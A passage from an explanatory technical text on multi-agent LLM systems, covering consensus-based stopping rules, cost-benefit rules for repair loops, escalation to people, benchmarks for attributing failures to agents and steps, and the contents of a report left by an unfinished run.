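For several agents answering the same question, *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* defines agreement as stable when one answer has the support of at least α agents for β rounds in a row. The default for three agents is α = 2 and β = 2.

The paper's protocol, Aegean, works as follows:

1. A leader sends the task to all the agents, and each one solves it.
2. Once a majority have replied, the leader sends their answers and reasoning to everyone.
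3. Each agent revises its answer, and the leader again waits only for a majority.
4. The leader counts how many rounds the leading answer has kept at least α supporters. If a different answer takes the lead, the count restarts at one.
5. When the count reaches β, the leader returns the answer and cancels any agents still working.

Suppose two of three agents answer 17 in the first round, and two answer 13 in the second. A simple majority vote would return 17 after the first round. Aegean restarts its count and returns 13 if at least two agents still answer 13 in the third round.

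On four sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times as fast as a baseline that ran a fixed number of rounds and waited for every agent. The baseline used 1.1 to 4.4 times as many tokens, and Aegean's accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the baseline's. The largest speed gain came under heavy load, when the baseline ran six rounds. Much of the time saved came from not waiting for slow models. On the AIME competition problems, the slowest model took 371 seconds per round and the fastest took 6.

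Requiring a second round of agreement (β = 2 instead of β = 1) raised accuracy on school mathematics from 85% to about 98%, while higher values added time without improving accuracy. In the *TUMIX* (2025) experiments, however, stopping when the majority answer held for two rounds did worse than asking a model, after at least two rounds, whether to stop.

Aegean also includes a proof that answers never get worse from round to round. The proof assumes that an agent's revised answer is at least as good as the best answer it has read, but the paper's own data contradict this. On AIME, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3% to 54.4% after reading solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which had been right 70% of the time. Llama must therefore have seen a correct solution and still answered wrongly in at least 15% of cases. The rule also can't detect a wrong answer that every agent keeps supporting. This is a serious gap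 because the errors of debating agents were closely correlated in experiments by Batra and colleagues.

### When another round is worth its cost

None of these signals includes the value of a better result. A rule based on marginal gain does. Stop when

V × Δ < c

where Δ is the expected rise in the chance of a correct result, V is the value of a correct result and c is the cost of one more round.

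In the accuracy model for critics, with the parameters used earlier, each round repairs 35% of faulty versions and spoils 6% of correct ones, so Δ = 0.35(1 − a) − 0.06a, where a is the chance that the current version is correct. Each round's gain is 0.59 times the previous round's. Suppose a correct payment page is worth $20 more than a faulty one, and a round costs $0.50.

| Round | Chance correct before the round | Gain | Value of the gain |
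|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.104 | $2.08 |
| 2 | 0.704 | 0.061 | $1.23 |
| 3 | 0.765 | 0.036 | $0.72 |
| 4 | 0.802 | 0.021 | $0.43 |

The loop should stop after three rounds because the fourth would cost more than it is worth. The gains shrink so quickly that even doubling the value of a correct page justifies only about 1.3 more rounds. The loop shouldn't start if the first draft is already above the model's limit of about 0.85.

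Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, apply a similar rule to individual plans, using the critic's verdicts. If a repair fixes a faulty plan with probability r and damages a correct one with probability d, another repair helps only while the chance that the plan is correct is below

r / (r + d)

With the earlier values of r = 0.5 and d = 0.3, this threshold is 0.625. If the critic flags a draft that started with a 0.60 chance of being correct, that chance falls to 0.30, so the loop should repair it. A draft that started at 0.95 still has a 0.84 chance after being flagged, so the loop should keep it.

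Wu and colleagues' system, VRR-Stop, collects eight critic verdicts per round and estimates the error rates from past verdicts and up to 300 labelled repairs. They tested it on school mathematics with small models, including a stress test in which a mismatched prompt made repairs harmful. In the stress test, 70.0% of first answers were correct, and five compulsory repairs reduced accuracy to 11.6%. VRR-Stop reached 72.2% with an average of 0.72 repairs, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement over making no repairs. Under favourable conditions, five repairs raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, while VRR-Stop reached 84.5%, so it stopped some useful repairs.

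The rule failed badly with a Llama critic that approved correct answers only 3 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 22.3%. For critics this weak, the paper proposes a simpler safeguard that keeps the current best answer unless a new one gets at least five more of the eight votes. With this safeguard, accuracy was 79.3%.

A measured score is a firmer basis for deciding when to stop than a critic's votes. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, had three models improve the speed and memory use of code, while a program tested every version and kept the best one. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four of ten rounds, but the cost rose steadily at $0.0025 to $0.01 per round. They proved that if gains shrink as the score rises and the program never discards its best version, the best policy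 is to stop at the same target score in every round. On 50 new tasks, this policy beat every fixed limit from one to six rounds when measured by the value of the code minus the cost.

Marginal-gain rules still depend on estimates from similar past work. They can stop a loop too early when a repair needs two rounds and the first brings no visible gain, and they can let a stuck loop continue when the estimated chance of repair is too high for the task. The loop therefore still needs a cap in case the rule fails to stop it.

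### Escalating to a person

A person should take over when the automatic remedies have failed or when the decision isn't the agents' to make. After five failed repeats, GenBrain AI's rule is to split the task into smaller steps, mark it as blocked with a specific reason, or escalate it. The company warns that software has to enforce this rule, because an agent may not follow it if it's only written in its instructions. Some errors justify escalation after one failure because retrying can't fix them, such as a payment provider's reply that only the owner can activate the account.

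False alarms interrupt a person and delay sound work. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, measured how often automatic halts were mistaken. The system checks every handoff between agents against written limits, such as a maximum discount, without using a language model. In tests on six simulated workflows, it halted 94 runs, and 35 of the halts (37%) were false alarms caused by faults in the checks. When Elina counted those halts as failed work, teams with the checks scored below teams without them in four of the six workflows.

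The first version of the paper reported improvements in all six, partly because some of its scoring programs counted any early halt as a prevented error. Anyone testing a stopping rule should therefore check whether the stopped runs would have failed, for example by letting a sample of them continue.

Escalation can also bring help too late, because agents may not notice they need it or the person may be away. The harness can limit the delay by continuing with steps that don't depend on the person's answer. The guesthouse agents could finish the booking page while they wait for the owner to activate the payment account.

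### Finding the agent and step at fault

Stopping a loop doesn't reveal what caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to test whether language models can find the cause from a trace. It contains 184 failures from 127 agent systems, all generated by an algorithm except Magentic-One. For each failure, three experts identified the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

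GPT-4o looked for the mistake in three ways. It read the whole trace at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. The table shows how often each method was right when the model didn't have the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
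|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole trace at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

Averaged over tests with and without the correct answer, the best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. On the short traces of the generated systems, random guessing found the right step more often than any method in the table. On the longest Magentic-One traces, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

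Approximate answers were more useful. The method that reads the whole trace located the error to within five steps in 43% of Magentic-One failures. Finding the agent first and then checking only its steps raised exact accuracy to 12.3%, but used 149,000 tokens per failure. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault, so developers can learn more from many failures together than from a single verdict.

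Later work trains models for this job. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), AgenTracer, a trained model with 8 billion parameters, was more accurate on Who&When than larger general models. *StepFinder* (2026) trains on invented failures, for which a language model writes both the failed run and its cause. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) uses for its experiments, is much larger than Who&When, with 12,326 failures from 15 agent frameworks. Its creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known.

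Higher scores don't necessarily mean better diagnosis. *Structural Baselines Matter* warns that a method can score well by exploiting where labelled errors tend to fall in the trace, and it reports only the improvement over a guess based on position. Some failures have no single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats attribution as ambiguous and uses expert labels from several perspectives.

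In the guesthouse livelock, for example, the decisive error under the Who&When definition is the booking executor's date check at turn 2, since a narrower check would have prevented the loop. The orchestrator could also have prevented it at turn 3 by giving one executor both requirements. Changing how the orchestrator assigns repairs is probably the more useful fix, because it would prevent similar livelocks in other parts of the site.

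### What an unfinished run should report

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends that an agent that can't finish should report what it achieved, why it stopped and what might help, and save its state so the work can resume. Magentic-One's orchestrator gives its best guess if it has no final answer. Such a guess needs a clear label, or the next agent may treat it as fact.

The report should also identify the version it is handing over. That should be the best version so far, which may not be the last. Suppose the guesthouse harness allowed one retry and then stopped the livelock when the same assignment came up for the third time. It could leave this report:

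```
Status        stopped unfinished; no agents running
Reason        same assignment proposed three times in the same state
Spent         12 minutes, 240,000 tokens in this loop
Version kept  turn 8: payments work, but guests can book past dates
Tried         date check on every save (twice); blocks late payments
Not tried     date check only when a guest creates a booking
Not run       final tests of the whole site
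Outside       no real charges made, no emails sent
Needed        one executor allowed to change both pages
To resume     saved files, current plan and test results from turn 8
```

The "Tried" line keeps a new agent from adding the date check again, and the "Outside" line lists effects that restoring the saved files can't reverse.
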